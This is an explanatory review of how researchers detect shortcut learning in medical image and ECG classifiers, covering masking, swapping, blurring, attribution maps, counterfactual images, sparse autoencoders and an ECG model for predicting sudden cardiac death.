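A removal test hides the part of the image that should matter and checks whether a model can still give the right answer. *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets* (2019) progressively removed the cues that dermatologists use. The first altered set kept the outline of each lesion but not its interior. The second covered the lesion with a black box, which also hid the border. In the third, the box filled at least about 70% of the image, so its size no longer revealed the size of most lesions.

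If a network trained on the third set can still predict cancer, the rest of the image must contain information about the diagnosis. Some of that information could be legitimate, such as sun damage to the surrounding skin, and a network trained on ordinary images might not use it. *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?* (2020) ran the opposite test by erasing the background. Performance fell by 4.8% with ordinary images, but by 11.3% when the largest box covered the lesion. Networks trained with the lesion hidden rely more on the background, so their success exaggerates how much an ordinary network depends on it.

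*Mask of truth* trained and tested networks on chest X-rays from a Spanish hospital with a box over the lungs. These networks reached an AUC of at least 0.85 for fluid around the lungs and 0.74 for pneumonia. A simple model using only the patient's birth year and sex and the direction of the X-ray beam reached 0.72 and 0.60, so the visible parts of the films contained more information about disease than those three facts. To find out what an ordinary network uses, however, researchers have to train it on complete images and hide parts only during testing. When *Mask of truth* did this with the same hospital's X-rays, the networks did better with the lungs hidden than with only the lungs visible.

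The researchers also gave a radiology resident films with the lungs hidden. The resident identified two of the 35 cases of disease in those films, one of which was an enlarged heart that was still visible. The networks evidently used patterns that this doctor did not.

Some of those patterns may not be shortcuts. Fluid collects in the space around the lungs, which a close-fitting mask can miss. The ordinary networks also did much better when the researchers showed them a rectangle around the lungs instead of cutting along the lungs' outline, perhaps because the rectangle included useful anatomy. Part of the difference may also be because the training data contained nothing like a pair of lungs on a black background.

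A mask can introduce a new cue. Glaucoma damages the optic nerve, and doctors look for it in the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. On retinal photographs, networks reached an AUC of 0.78 with only the disc visible and 0.58 with the disc hidden. But when the researchers slightly enlarged the visible area in only the healthy or only the glaucoma photographs, the AUC of the disc-only networks could reach 1.0. These networks responded to the size of the visible area, although disc size alone is not a sign of glaucoma.

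Researchers can also remove a cue by leaving out the images that contain it. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, so a drain on an X-ray predicts a collapsed lung, but usually one that a doctor has already found. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) reports that performance at detecting collapsed lungs fell in two large collections when the researchers excluded X-rays with drains. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, cite an earlier network with an AUC of 0.940 on X-rays with drains and 0.770 on those without. When they tested the image-reading part of MedCLIP, a medical vision-language model, the figures were 0.840 and 0.812.

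MedCLIP may still rely on drains despite the smaller gap. Pedersen and colleagues also divided the films without a collapsed lung by whether they showed a drain. If every film in a group shows a drain, the drain cannot help a model separate the sick patients from the others, however much the model relies on it. The drain labels for those films were also unreliable, because another network had produced them. Pedersen and colleagues inspected five films and found a drain in three that the network had labelled as having none. Five films are too few to estimate an error rate, but labelling errors make a comparison between the groups less reliable.

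### Reversing a cue

A swap test keeps the cue in the image but reverses its link to the label. DeGrave and colleagues did this by exchanging the side letters on two chest X-rays. Pavlak and colleagues did it for a whole dataset. They heavily compressed 1,000 images of skin lesions, choosing malignant lesions more often than benign ones, and trained networks on the result. In the test images, they compressed every benign lesion and no malignant ones. The stronger the link between compression and malignancy had been in training, the further the AUC fell, and it soon dropped below 0.5, which means the networks were ranking benign lesions as more suspicious than malignant ones.

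An AUC below 0.5 is strong evidence of dependence on the cue, because a network that had merely failed to learn about cancer would score about 0.5. But the size of the drop does not reliably predict how the network would perform in a clinic. A network that follows the scanner mark would get every case wrong if the mark always indicated the wrong diagnosis, but it would get half of them right at the new hospital in the earlier example.

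Removing a real object from an image is harder than changing the image's compression. *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (2023) uses a generative model to remove an object, such as a pacemaker, from a chest X-ray while leaving the signs of disease unchanged. The researchers then measure how much the classifier's confidence changes. To check the method, they train classifiers on datasets with weaker and stronger links between the object and the disease. If the test works, removing the object should change confidence more in classifiers trained with a stronger link.

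The generative model may change more than the pacemaker, so a team can also make edits of similar size elsewhere in the image for comparison, as DeGrave and colleagues did with their random patches.

### Varying how strongly a model encodes an attribute

Researchers cannot swap a patient's age as cleanly as a letter, because ageing affects much of the film. It also affects the risk of many diseases, so some use of age may be appropriate. Brown and colleagues therefore altered the models instead of the images. Their method, *shortcut testing*, has four steps:

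1. They give a network two outputs, one for the disease and one for the patient's age, which share most of the network.
2. During training, they multiply the age output's influence on the shared part by a chosen number. A positive number makes the shared part encode age more strongly, and a negative one suppresses age.
3. They freeze the shared part and fit a new final layer to predict age. The smaller its average error, the more strongly the model encodes age.
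4. They measure how the model's rates of correct detections and false alarms change with age, and check whether this unfairness varies with the strength of the encoding across many models.

Age predictions based on an ordinary model for detecting fluid around the lungs were off by 11.9 years on average. The average error was 6.4 years for a network trained only to predict age, and 13.6 years for guessing the average age every time. The ordinary model therefore encoded age only weakly.

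The model still used age as a shortcut to some extent. In the original training data, patients with fluid were only about three years older on average than those without it. Even so, models that encoded age more strongly tended to be slightly less fair (a rank correlation of 0.22 in magnitude, p = 0.016). This correlation was about a third of the one found after exaggerating the age difference.

Brown and colleagues also tested race in models that detect an enlarged heart. The more strongly a model encoded race, the more its error rates differed between Black and White patients (a correlation of 0.47). This goes further than the finding that disease models encode race, because changing the encoding changed the errors. Some of the models were fairer than the ordinary model and just as accurate, so using race brought no evident benefit.

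The test requires a record of the attribute for each patient and many rounds of training. It can show that a shortcut is present in a training setup, but not how much harm the shortcut does. If a group is small, chance differences in its error rates can also produce a misleading correlation. Suppressing age may remove real signs of disease that change with age. With the original data, suppressing age made the models slightly fairer but less accurate.

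### Blurring mammograms for radiologists and networks

To find out whether a network uses different cues from doctors, researchers have to give both the same altered images. In *Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis* (2022), Makino, Jastrzębski and colleagues did this with mammograms, the X-rays used to screen for breast cancer. They blurred the images to remove a known kind of information, fine detail, while leaving the broad shapes.

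They used nine levels, from no blur to a filter that weakened all detail finer than about 4 millimetres on the breast. The filter first splits an image into patterns of different fineness. It then multiplies the strength of each pattern by

$$M = \exp\left(-\frac{D^2}{2D_0^2}\right),$$

where $D$ is the pattern's spatial frequency and $D_0$ sets the level of blur. A pattern with $D = D_0$ keeps about 61% of its strength, and finer patterns keep less.

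Ten radiologists each read the same 720 screening exams and judged whether each breast contained a cancer. Of the 1,440 breasts, 62 had cancer. Each radiologist read each exam only once, at a randomly chosen level of blur, because a radiologist who had seen an exam sharp might remember it when it came back blurred. Five copies of a neural network, trained from different random starts, judged every exam at all nine levels.

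This left eight of every nine combinations of exam and blur level empty for each radiologist. One radiologist might also have been given the harder exams at a particular level, or might simply call more cases malignant than the others do. Makino and colleagues separated these influences with a statistical model. For reader $r$, breast $n$, blur level $s$ and lesion type $g$, the probability of the answer "malignant" is

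$$P(\text{malignant}) = \sigma\big(b_g + \mu_n + \gamma_{s,g} + \nu_{r,g}\big),$$

where $\sigma$ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The term $b_g$ is the general tendency for that type of lesion, $\mu_n$ describes the individual case, and $\nu_{r,g}$ describes the reader's habits. The remaining term, $\gamma_{s,g}$, is the effect of the blur. If it is negative, blurring makes readers less likely to call such lesions malignant. The researchers fitted the model separately to the radiologists and the networks and used it to fill in the missing answers. They could then also measure how well each group separated cancers from other cases at each level.

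They analysed two types of lesion. *Microcalcifications* are tiny specks of calcium that radiologists often have to zoom in to see. *Soft-tissue lesions* include masses and distortions of the surrounding tissue, which radiologists judge over a larger area.

Blurring microcalcifications made both radiologists and networks less confident and less accurate. These specks are themselves fine detail, so this does not show whether radiologists and networks used the same cues. Blurring soft-tissue lesions barely affected the radiologists, but it made the networks less confident and worse at separating cancers from other cases. The networks therefore depended on fine detail that the radiologists did not need.

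To check whether the networks did worse only because they had never seen blurred images, Makino and colleagues trained new networks on images with the same blur as the test images. For microcalcifications, the new networks still did worse as the blur increased, so the fine detail contained information that they needed. For soft-tissue lesions, the new networks separated cancers from other cases about as well as the original networks did on sharp images.

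The networks had learned to use the fine detail in soft-tissue lesions, but networks without it did just as well, so the detail was not a hidden sign of cancer that gave them an advantage. Relying on it made them fragile when an image was blurred. A similar blur occurs in practice because patients sometimes move during a mammogram.

A further experiment tested which parts of the image contained the fine detail that the networks used. Seven radiologists marked up to three of the most suspicious regions in each image from 120 of the exams. The researchers then blurred only the marked regions, only the rest of the image, or the whole image. For soft-tissue lesions, blurring everything outside the marked regions harmed the networks' predictions about as much as blurring the whole image. Blurring only the marked regions did less harm. Much of the detail that the networks used was therefore outside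 the regions that radiologists found most suspicious. However, the marked regions were small, so blurring the rest also altered far more of the image.

The difference between radiologists and networks disappeared when Makino and colleagues combined the two types of lesion. Invented figures for 60 cancers show how this can happen:

| Extra cancers missed because of blur | 30 with microcalcifications | 30 soft-tissue lesions | All 60 |
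|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| Networks | 6 | 6 | 12 |

In the totals, radiologists and networks appear to respond to blur in the same way, although they differ on both types of lesion. This is a form of *Simpson's paradox*, in which a pattern within groups disappears or reverses in the combined data. The Warwick researchers divided their tumours into subgroups for a similar reason.

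Dividing the cases also leaves fewer in each group. The 720 exams contained only about 30 malignant soft-tissue lesions, so the ten radiologists together gave roughly 33 judgements of such lesions at each level of blur, and a small effect on them could have gone unnoticed. The contrast between radiologists and networks is better supported, because it appeared with two different network designs and remained when the researchers ignored the three mildest levels of blur, which people may not be able to see. Both designs date from 2020 or earlier, so the result doesn't show how current models read mammograms.

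### Why a second hospital is not enough

External validation is the usual check before clinical use, and it can expose shortcuts specific to one dataset. In *Mask of truth*, networks that had learned to diagnose disease without seeing the lungs did well on Spanish films, but most of what they had learned did not transfer to films from an American collection, where their AUCs were only 0.51 to 0.63.

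A good external result is harder to interpret, because the same shortcut may work at both hospitals. Suppose the second hospital also sends its sicker patients to a scanner that leaves the mark. A model that follows the mark would again be right in 95% of cases, compared with 85% for a model that follows the lesion. The first model's accuracy would fall to 50% only when one of the hospitals started assigning patients to scanners at random, and only at that hospital.

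Chest drains are a more realistic example. Hospitals in many countries use them to treat a collapsed lung, so a model that detects drains could pass an external test in any of those countries. Like a model that relies on pacemakers, it would fail on patients not yet treated. A high score can also come from something other than the image, as the mirage study showed with a model that was never given an X-ray. Young, Fernandez and colleagues (2021) warn clinicians in *Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness* against reading too much into an acceptable AUC.

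A poor external result does not prove that a model used a shortcut either. The networks trained on complete Spanish films also did much worse on the American ones, with AUCs of 0.56 to 0.72. Shortcuts may be one reason, but the patients, equipment and labelling methods differed too. Makino and colleagues chose blurring over a change of hospital because changing hospitals, though more realistic, alters so many things at once that nobody can say exactly which information has changed.

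External data are more informative when they include enough cases in which the suspected cue is present without the disease, or the disease without the cue. When the cue is a chest drain, these are patients who have a drain for another reason and patients with an untreated collapsed lung. A team can then report the model's accuracy on those patients separately, but only for a cue it already suspects.

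### Cues that nobody recorded

The Allen School's *More than skin deep* (2024) describes an audit which found that the pinkness of the skin around a lesion, or the presence of hair, unexpectedly affected the decisions of one or more melanoma classifiers. Dermatologists would not usually consider either medically relevant. Neither was among the ISIC attributes that Drenkow and colleagues audited, so G-AUDIT could not have ranked them. Shortcut testing has the same limitation, and researchers cannot deliberately swap a cue they have not thought of.

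Researchers can run a removal test without naming the cue, as long as they decide which part of the image should matter. Covering the lesion could reveal that a classifier relies on the surrounding skin, even if nobody had thought of the skin's pinkness as a cue. But the test cannot distinguish a good cue from a bad one in the same part of the image. Hiding the optic disc removes both the signs of glaucoma and the disc's size, so a network that relied only on size would fail, just as a sound one would.

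## What can be learned about a model's cues by looking inside it?

Someone has to choose which part of an image to hide or swap in a test, so researchers have also tried to identify a model's cues from its internal calculations. Some of these methods have revealed shortcuts that nobody suspected, but much of the evidence that the methods work comes from shortcuts that researchers had planted or already knew about.

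### Attribution maps

One way to make an attribution map is *layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP), which works backwards from the output. At each layer, it splits the score of every unit among the units that fed into it, in proportion to what they contributed. If unit $i$ contributed $z_{ij}$ to unit $j$, whose score is $R_j$, then unit $i$ receives

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{k} z_{kj}}\, R_j .$$

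If a unit has a score of 6 and received 2 from one unit and 1 from another, it passes 4 back to the first and 2 back to the second. At the end, the pixels' scores add up to the model's output.

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, applied LRP to an older type of image classifier trained on part of a collection of 9,963 everyday photographs. On some horse pictures, the LRP maps highlighted the lower left corner, which contained a tag naming the picture's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures carried this tag, and nobody had noticed. Removing the tag weakened the classifier's "horse" output, and pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the classifier's answer from car to horse. A neural network tested on the same pictures relied on the horse and rider instead.

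An attribution map shows which pixels are credited for a model's output, but not which of their properties matters. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) trained a network to recognise smiles in photographs that all carried a watermark. The watermark was usually bolder on smiling faces, and the network used that boldness as its cue. The maps highlighted the watermark, so someone who saw only a few of them could easily have thought the cue was the watermark's presence.

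### Clustering thousands of maps

Reading maps one at a time is slow, and it can miss a cue that appears in only some images. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed *spectral relevance analysis* (SpRAy), which computes a map for every image in a class and measures how similar each pair of maps is. One possible measure for maps $h_i$ and $h_j$ is

$$s_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert h_i - h_j \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

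which is 1 for identical maps and close to 0 for very different ones. The number $\sigma$ sets how quickly the similarity falls. An algorithm then groups similar maps, and a person looks at examples from each group to work out what they have in common.

SpRAy found four groups for the horse classifier. In one, the classifier relied on the horse and rider, and in another, on hurdles and other riding equipment. In the other two, it relied on the source tag, with one group for upright pictures and one for wide pictures.

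SpRAy also revealed a shortcut in the neural network that had seemed sound. The network accepted only square pictures, so the software filled in the edges of the others. On aeroplane pictures this padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it as a cue. The researchers had missed this when they inspected maps for all 20 classes by hand. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output, which is good evidence that clustering can find a shortcut nobody planted or suspected.

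### Maps of planted shortcuts

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted shortcuts in images to measure how reliably explanations expose them. In one experiment, they added a hospital tag to the hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty and trained a network to sort X-rays by bone age. They also used stripes and a blurred background as shortcuts, and repeated the tests with knee X-rays and photographs of dogs.

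Researchers confirmed that each faulty network relied on its planted cue by adding the cue to images the network had put in other classes. More than 85% of these images switched to the class linked to the cue, compared with fewer than 10% for the non-faulty networks.

The table shows how closely the maps for tagged images resembled an ideal map that marks only the tag. A score of 1 means the two are identical. The gradient method measures how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly, and the other three methods are variations on it.

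| Method | Hand X-rays, faulty network | Hand X-rays, sound network | Dogs, faulty network | Dogs, sound network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

All four methods highlighted the tag when the network relied on it, but they also highlighted it when the network did not. On the dog photographs, the gradient maps matched the tag slightly better for the network that did not rely on it. A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence of a shortcut. In 2018, Adebayo and other colleagues had replaced the weights of trained networks with random numbers and found that some maps, including those from guided backpropagation, hardly changed. Such maps partly trace the edges in an image, so they can highlight a tag because it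 has sharp edges, even if the network does not rely on it.

Maps of images without the tag did not show that the faulty network relied on it. Three of the methods produced rather different maps for the faulty and sound networks, but an engineer with only the faulty network cannot make that comparison. None of the methods reliably revealed a network's reliance on the blurred background, even when the researchers knew to look for it.

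The team also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a dog classifier. People who saw no explanations and had no warning about shortcuts gave both the sound and the faulty classifier a median rating of 4. With SmoothGrad maps but no warning, the median was 4 for the sound classifier and 3 for the faulty one, so the maps made people somewhat doubtful of the faulty classifier but did not lead them to reject it. Among those warned about possible shortcuts, only people using an explanation based on named concepts rejected the faulty classifier, with a median of 2.

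*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposed a different measure and concluded that some explanations may be effective even for unknown shortcuts. Both conclusions could be right if a computer can detect differences between explanations that people miss.

### Comparing maps across models

*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (December 2025) introduced OSCAR, a method that replaces visual inspection with a statistical comparison. To test whether a diagnostic model uses sex as a shortcut, OSCAR needs two more models, one trained to make the same diagnosis on data balanced by sex and one trained to predict the patient's sex.

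OSCAR divides the attribution maps into regions and ranks the regions by importance for each model. It then removes from the first and third models' rankings whatever the balanced model's ranking can predict, and calculates the correlation between what is left:

$$\rho = \operatorname{corr}(e_{\text{test}},\, e_{\text{sex}}).$$

A high value means that the tested model gives more weight than the balanced one does to the regions useful for predicting sex.

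The researchers tested OSCAR on hair colour in photographs of faces, fluid around the lungs on chest X-rays, and Alzheimer's disease on brain scans. They made sex a strong shortcut in the training data. Only 50 of the 10,000 face photographs were exceptions to the link between sex and hair colour, and the chest X-rays were equally skewed. The correlations ranged from 0.76 to 0.97. As the researchers added exceptions to the training data, the correlation fell towards zero for chest X-rays and became negative for faces.

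In one of the chest X-ray networks, the internal values predicted the patient's sex almost as well after balanced training (an AUC of 0.909) as after the most biased training (0.924). OSCAR's correlation changed much more, so it seems to track how much a model uses sex rather than just how well it encodes it.

The researchers then gave less weight to the regions that OSCAR linked to sex and more to those it linked to the task. They measured *worst-group accuracy*, the lowest accuracy for any combination of sex and correct answer. For one face network, it rose from 20.8% to 74.8%, but it averaged only 21.1% when they moved the weights to the wrong places. For chest X-rays, it rose from 25.9% to 30.3% in one network and fell from 34.6% to 33.4% in another. OSCAR had therefore located something useful in the faces but much less in the X-rays, where both the fluid and the signs of sex can be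 spread widely.

OSCAR requires roughly aligned images and a recorded attribute that someone already suspects the model uses. It can show where in an image a model picks up information about a patient's sex, even if no one knows which visual pattern is involved, but it would not have found the blue padding. The researchers suggest that shadows from breast tissue may explain the chest X-ray results, but warn that this human explanation may not match what the models do.

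### Counterfactual images

The smallest change that flips a classifier's answer is often imperceptible, so researchers make counterfactual images with a generative model that produces changes people can see. DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, used this approach to audit five skin-lesion classifiers, including two smartphone apps. The journal version is *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (2023). Their procedure has five steps:

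1. They freeze the classifier, so its use of cues cannot change during the audit.
2. They train a generator to redraw images. It has to make each image realistic, keep it similar to the original and obtain a requested score from the classifier. Training also discourages changes that do not affect the score.
3. For each original, the generator draws one version that the classifier scores as benign and one that it scores as malignant. Raising the requested score gradually makes a cue more pronounced, so it is easier to recognise.
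4. They discard pairs that failed to get the requested answers or that contain visible drawing errors.
5. Two dermatologists independently examine the remaining pairs in random order, without knowing which version is which. They choose the one that looks more like melanoma and describe the differences in their own words.

Comparing the two redrawn versions with each other, instead of with the original, reduces the risk of mistaking a side effect of redrawing for a cue. A study of heart risk used the same kind of gradual alteration on electrocardiograms.

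The dermatologists reviewed thousands of images. Darker pigment in the lesion was the most common difference for every classifier. Nearly all classifiers treated it as a sign of melanoma, as dermatologists do. ModelDerm did not do so on images taken through a dermatologist's magnifying instrument, but its training data included no images of this kind. Some classifiers also responded to other recognised signs, such as several colours within one lesion or a bluish-white veil.

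This audit found that hair and pink skin unexpectedly influenced classifiers. Brown spots on the surrounding skin and the skin's texture also affected some classifiers. A pinker background made the classifier DeepDerm more likely to output "benign", but it made the app Scanoma more likely to output "malignant".

The researchers checked this finding without the generator by shifting the colours of 20,260 images by known amounts. The outputs of DeepDerm and Scanoma again moved in opposite directions. This is strong evidence that the classifiers depended on colour balance, a cue that nobody had deliberately added and that can change with the camera or the lighting.

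A cue's frequency does not show how strongly it affects the output. The dermatologists noted a pinker background most often, in 42% of pairs, for a classifier modelled on a competition winner, but the colour shift changed DeepDerm's output the most. Agreement with experts is also different from accuracy. Scanoma agreed best with the dermatologists about which image looked malignant, but other classifiers detected melanoma better.

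DeGrave and colleagues expect that attribution maps would have missed most of these cues. Pigment, redness and the number of colours can all be features of the same part of a lesion, and a pink tint covers the whole image. A map that highlights the lesion would look much the same whichever of the lesion's properties the model used.

Counterfactual images show the property itself, but experts still have to interpret it. Brown spots may indicate sun exposure, which increases the risk of melanoma, and hair may indicate where on the body the lesion is. Either explanation could be correct, or the cue could come from an accident of data collection. The classifiers also tended to treat darker surrounding skin as a sign of malignancy, but the generator could not separate skin tone from lighting. The team tested colour balance directly because software can change it alone, but software cannot yet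 reliably do this for most of the other cues.

Google Research's *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* describes a similar procedure for chest X-rays and photographs of the eye. Its expert panel includes social scientists as well as doctors, because a visible difference may come from how patients live or receive care rather than from the disease.

Better generators do not remove the need for such checks. *Development and validation of an AI algorithm* reports that experts found its counterfactual retinal images realistic, but a realistic change can still be a shortcut. *Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology* altered tissue images to change the predicted microsatellite instability, then tested the altered images on three other classifiers. The other classifiers' predictions moved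 in the same direction, so the changes were not just a quirk of one classifier. However, all of the classifiers could share a shortcut, particularly if they learned from slides with the same differences between hospitals.

The method also favours cues that humans can interpret, because the generator has to produce realistic images and the doctors can describe only what they notice. DeGrave and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed patterns that only the classifiers use.

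### Concepts and sparse autoencoders

A *concept probe* looks for a named concept in a model's internal values. Researchers collect images with and without the concept, such as a hospital tag, and fit a simple classifier that separates the two sets by those values. The classifier defines a direction $v$ along which the concept becomes more evident. This shows that the model encodes the concept. To test whether its output responds to the concept, they calculate

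$$S = \nabla f(a) \cdot v,$$

where $a$ stands for the internal values and $f$ turns them into the output. $S$ is the rate at which the output would change if the internal values moved slightly in the concept's direction.

In tests by Adebayo and colleagues, this method detected the planted tag and stripes when the list of concepts included them, and it raised fewer false alarms than attribution maps. It did not detect the blurred background even when the list included it. When the list contained only ordinary clinical concepts, the results for the faulty and sound networks were statistically indistinguishable.

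A *sparse autoencoder* does not require a list of concepts. It tries to separate features that overlap because of superposition, by rewriting the internal values $z$ as a sum of a few features from a large set:

$$z \approx b + \sum_j h_j d_j.$$

Here $d_j$ is the direction of feature $j$, $h_j$ is how active it is, and $b$ is a constant. For each part of an image, most of the $h_j$ are zero. A person can label a feature by examining the images that activate it most strongly.

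In November 2026, Fel, Kowal and colleagues used this method to look for shortcuts in diagnosing a collapsed lung (*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*). Each of their 1,152 training X-rays showed either both a collapsed lung and a chest drain or neither, so the drain predicted the diagnosis perfectly. A simple classifier built on RAD-DINO, a large pretrained X-ray model, had an accuracy of 33.3% on the worst of the four combinations of collapsed lung and drain (each present or absent). The same type of classifier reached 56.0% when trained on balanced data.

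They split RAD-DINO's internal values into 12,288 features, with at most 64 active at once, and kept the 120 that best distinguished X-rays showing a collapsed lung. They asked a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, to score how likely each feature was to be a misleading cue. It gave 38 of them at least 8 out of 10, including features for drains, heart-monitor wires, printed text and image borders.

The team used the flagged features to estimate eight directions in RAD-DINO's 768-dimensional internal space. Together, these contained almost all of the direction the team had separately calculated from human drain labels (0.983, where 1 means all of it). Eight random directions would typically contain about 0.1. Reducing the classifier's reliance on the eight directions raised its worst-group accuracy to about the level of balanced training, and sometimes higher. The test set had only 25 patients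 in each group, so one patient changes a group's accuracy by four percentage points.

This is good evidence that the method can find a major shortcut without drain labels for individual features, but weaker evidence that it can find an unsuspected one. Researchers already knew about drains, and the language model's instructions mentioned medical equipment. The team also estimated the directions from 600 X-rays chosen to balance patients with and without drains, which requires drain labels.

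A language model asked which features are not evidence of disease might flag a real sign of a collapsed lung as a shortcut if doctors had never noticed that sign. Its labels can also be plausible but wrong, as an expert's can.

### Shortcuts learned before any diagnosis

In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024; *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2025), Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues found that foundation models can favour misleading cues before anyone trains a medical classifier on them.

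Researchers trained a classifier on the internal values of PubMedCLIP, a model that learned to match medical images with text. They used 2,597 X-rays without COVID-19 from the NIH and 535 X-rays from an online COVID-19 collection. The classifier's average accuracy on patients with and without COVID-19 was 88.6%. It classified every NIH X-ray correctly, but in the online collection it wrongly identified COVID-19 in 40% of the patients who did not have it.

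To find out why, the researchers used a version of LRP that explains why a model represents two images as similar. It divides the similarity among pairs of features, one from each image. In pairs of COVID-19 X-rays, much of the similarity came from printed text. PubMedCLIP therefore represented these images as similar for the wrong reason before anyone had trained a classifier to recognise COVID-19. This fits the high rate of false alarms, since both sick and healthy patients' X-rays in the online collection could carry such text.

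The team tested this kind of cue more directly with CLIP, a general-purpose model that also learned from images and text. CLIP represented two rubbish trucks as similar partly because both pictures had a logo in the corner. When the team added the logo to every picture in a test of truck types, accuracy fell from 85.0% to 80.5%.

Two other models, SimCLR and Barlow Twins, relied on the truck, but in pictures of fish they responded mainly to the people holding the fish. These models learn by matching different crops of the same picture, and a person in the centre is often enough to match them. The training method can determine which cues a model emphasises, even without labels. BIFOLD warns that every specialised model built on the same foundation can inherit the problem.

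Better image quality can expose a model's reliance on a misleading cue. One model detected manufacturing defects by learning what normal products look like and reporting anything unusual. The attribution method showed that it relied partly on irrelevant fine detail in the background. When the researchers switched to a better image-resizing method, which smoothed out this detail, the share of defects the model missed rose from 4% to 26%. *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) had earlier found misleading cues in every anomaly-detection model it examined.

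### How the methods compare

Delzer and Bender compared ways of correcting shortcuts when data are scarce and the shortcut almost always agrees with the right answer. Methods that used explanations generally did better than the others. The most consistent was *counterfactual knowledge distillation*, which adds counterfactual images to the training data. Bender had helped develop it, so an independent comparison would be useful. The study measured how well the corrected models performed, which is only indirect evidence of how well each explanation had identified the shortcut.

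Several of the methods require labels showing which training images contain the shortcut. Delzer and Bender tested these methods once with correct labels and once with labels produced by SpRAy. When half of the digits in a dataset are coloured, SpRAy can easily separate those a network recognises by colour from those it recognises by shape. It performed poorly with more complex cues and when very few images broke the link between the shortcut and the answer. So few exceptions may not form a recognisable group. It was also hard to tell which corrected model was best, because the validation data contained very few cases in which the shortcut gave the wrong answer.

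## Which machine-discovered cues in medicine have held up?

The methods that expose shortcuts can also uncover cues that doctors would want to keep. A few machine-discovered cues in medicine have held up against determined attempts to explain them away. The best-tested comes from the electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity that doctors have read for more than a century.

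### A model that predicts sudden cardiac death

Sudden cardiac death kills about 300,000 Americans a year, according to Scientific American's *AI found a hidden heart-risk signal in 100-year-old ECG technology*. An implanted defibrillator can stop many of the lethal *arrhythmias*, or abnormal heart rhythms, but doctors struggle to work out who needs one. They mainly use left ventricular ejection fraction (LVEF), an ultrasound measurement of how much blood the heart's main pumping chamber pushes out with each beat. Many people who die suddenly had a normal result or never had the scan, and most defibrillators implanted because of a low result never fire.

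Obermeyer, Schubert and colleagues (2026), in *An ECG biomarker for sudden cardiac death discovered via deep learning*, looked for a better predictor in 441,614 ECGs from one Swedish region. They trained a standard 64-layer network to predict whether a death certificate would record a sudden cardiac death within a year of the ECG, and combined this with related predictions about LVEF and other causes of death. The label came from death certificates, so it did not depend on what a cardiologist had noticed in the ECG. A network trained to copy cardiologists' readings would probably not have learned a sign that they overlook.

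The researchers split the patients at random, trained the model on 30%, tested it on another 30%, and left the remaining 40% untouched. The journal's reviewers saw results from the second group, in which the model flagged 1.8% of ECGs as high risk. Sudden cardiac death followed within a year for 6.1% of these. The researchers had chosen the cut-off to match the risk in earlier defibrillator trials, where the median rate among patients without the device was 4.9%.

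They also told the journal's editor that they would retrain the model in exactly the same way on the other 60%, freeze it, and only then run the main tests on the untouched 40%. Patient Care Online's *Artificial Intelligence ECG Model Identifies Patients at Higher Risk* (2026) gives the published results.

| | Reviewed version | Published version |
|---|---|---|
| ECGs in the Swedish test | 89,414 | 119,541 |
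| Share flagged as high risk | 1.8% | 2.2% |
| Sudden cardiac death within a year, flagged group | 6.1% | 7.0% |
| AUC, Sweden (sudden cardiac death) | 0.837 | 0.872 |
| AUC, United States (dangerous arrhythmias) | 0.792 | 0.822 |
| AUC, Taiwan (cardiac arrest from arrhythmia) | 0.769 | 0.767 |

Researchers who try many versions of a model on the same patients tend to keep one that happens to suit those patients, and its performance then drops on new ones. Here the Swedish AUC went up, probably because the final model had twice as much training data. The increase is good evidence against overfitting but only weak evidence against shortcuts, because the holdout patients came from the same region and hospitals.

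Sudden cardiac death is so rare that even a good model is wrong about most of the people it flags. In the published version, 93% of the flagged group did not die suddenly within a year. The reviewed version also missed about four-fifths of the ECGs that preceded a sudden cardiac death. A table in the researchers' replies to the reviewers lists 538 such ECGs, but they came from only 112 patients.

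Patient Care Online reports that 86.1% of the flagged group had no known reduction in LVEF. Many of these patients had never had their LVEF measured by ultrasound, so the figure does not by itself show that the measurement failed. The subgroup figures in the reviewed version imply that about 53% of the flagged ECGs came from patients with no recorded LVEF, 28% from patients above the cut-off of 35%, and 19% from patients at or below it. It is fairer to look only at flagged patients whose measured LVEF was normal. The published model identified a group of these patients with a 6.4% annual rate of sudden cardiac death, compared with 4.6% for patients with reduced LVEF.

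### Tests in the United States and Taiwan

In the American test, which used 251,858 ECGs, the researchers counted recorded episodes of ventricular fibrillation or ventricular tachycardia, the arrhythmias that defibrillators treat, rather than sudden deaths. In the published version, such an episode followed within a year for 29.1% of the riskiest 2.2% of ECGs, compared with 3.8% of all ECGs.

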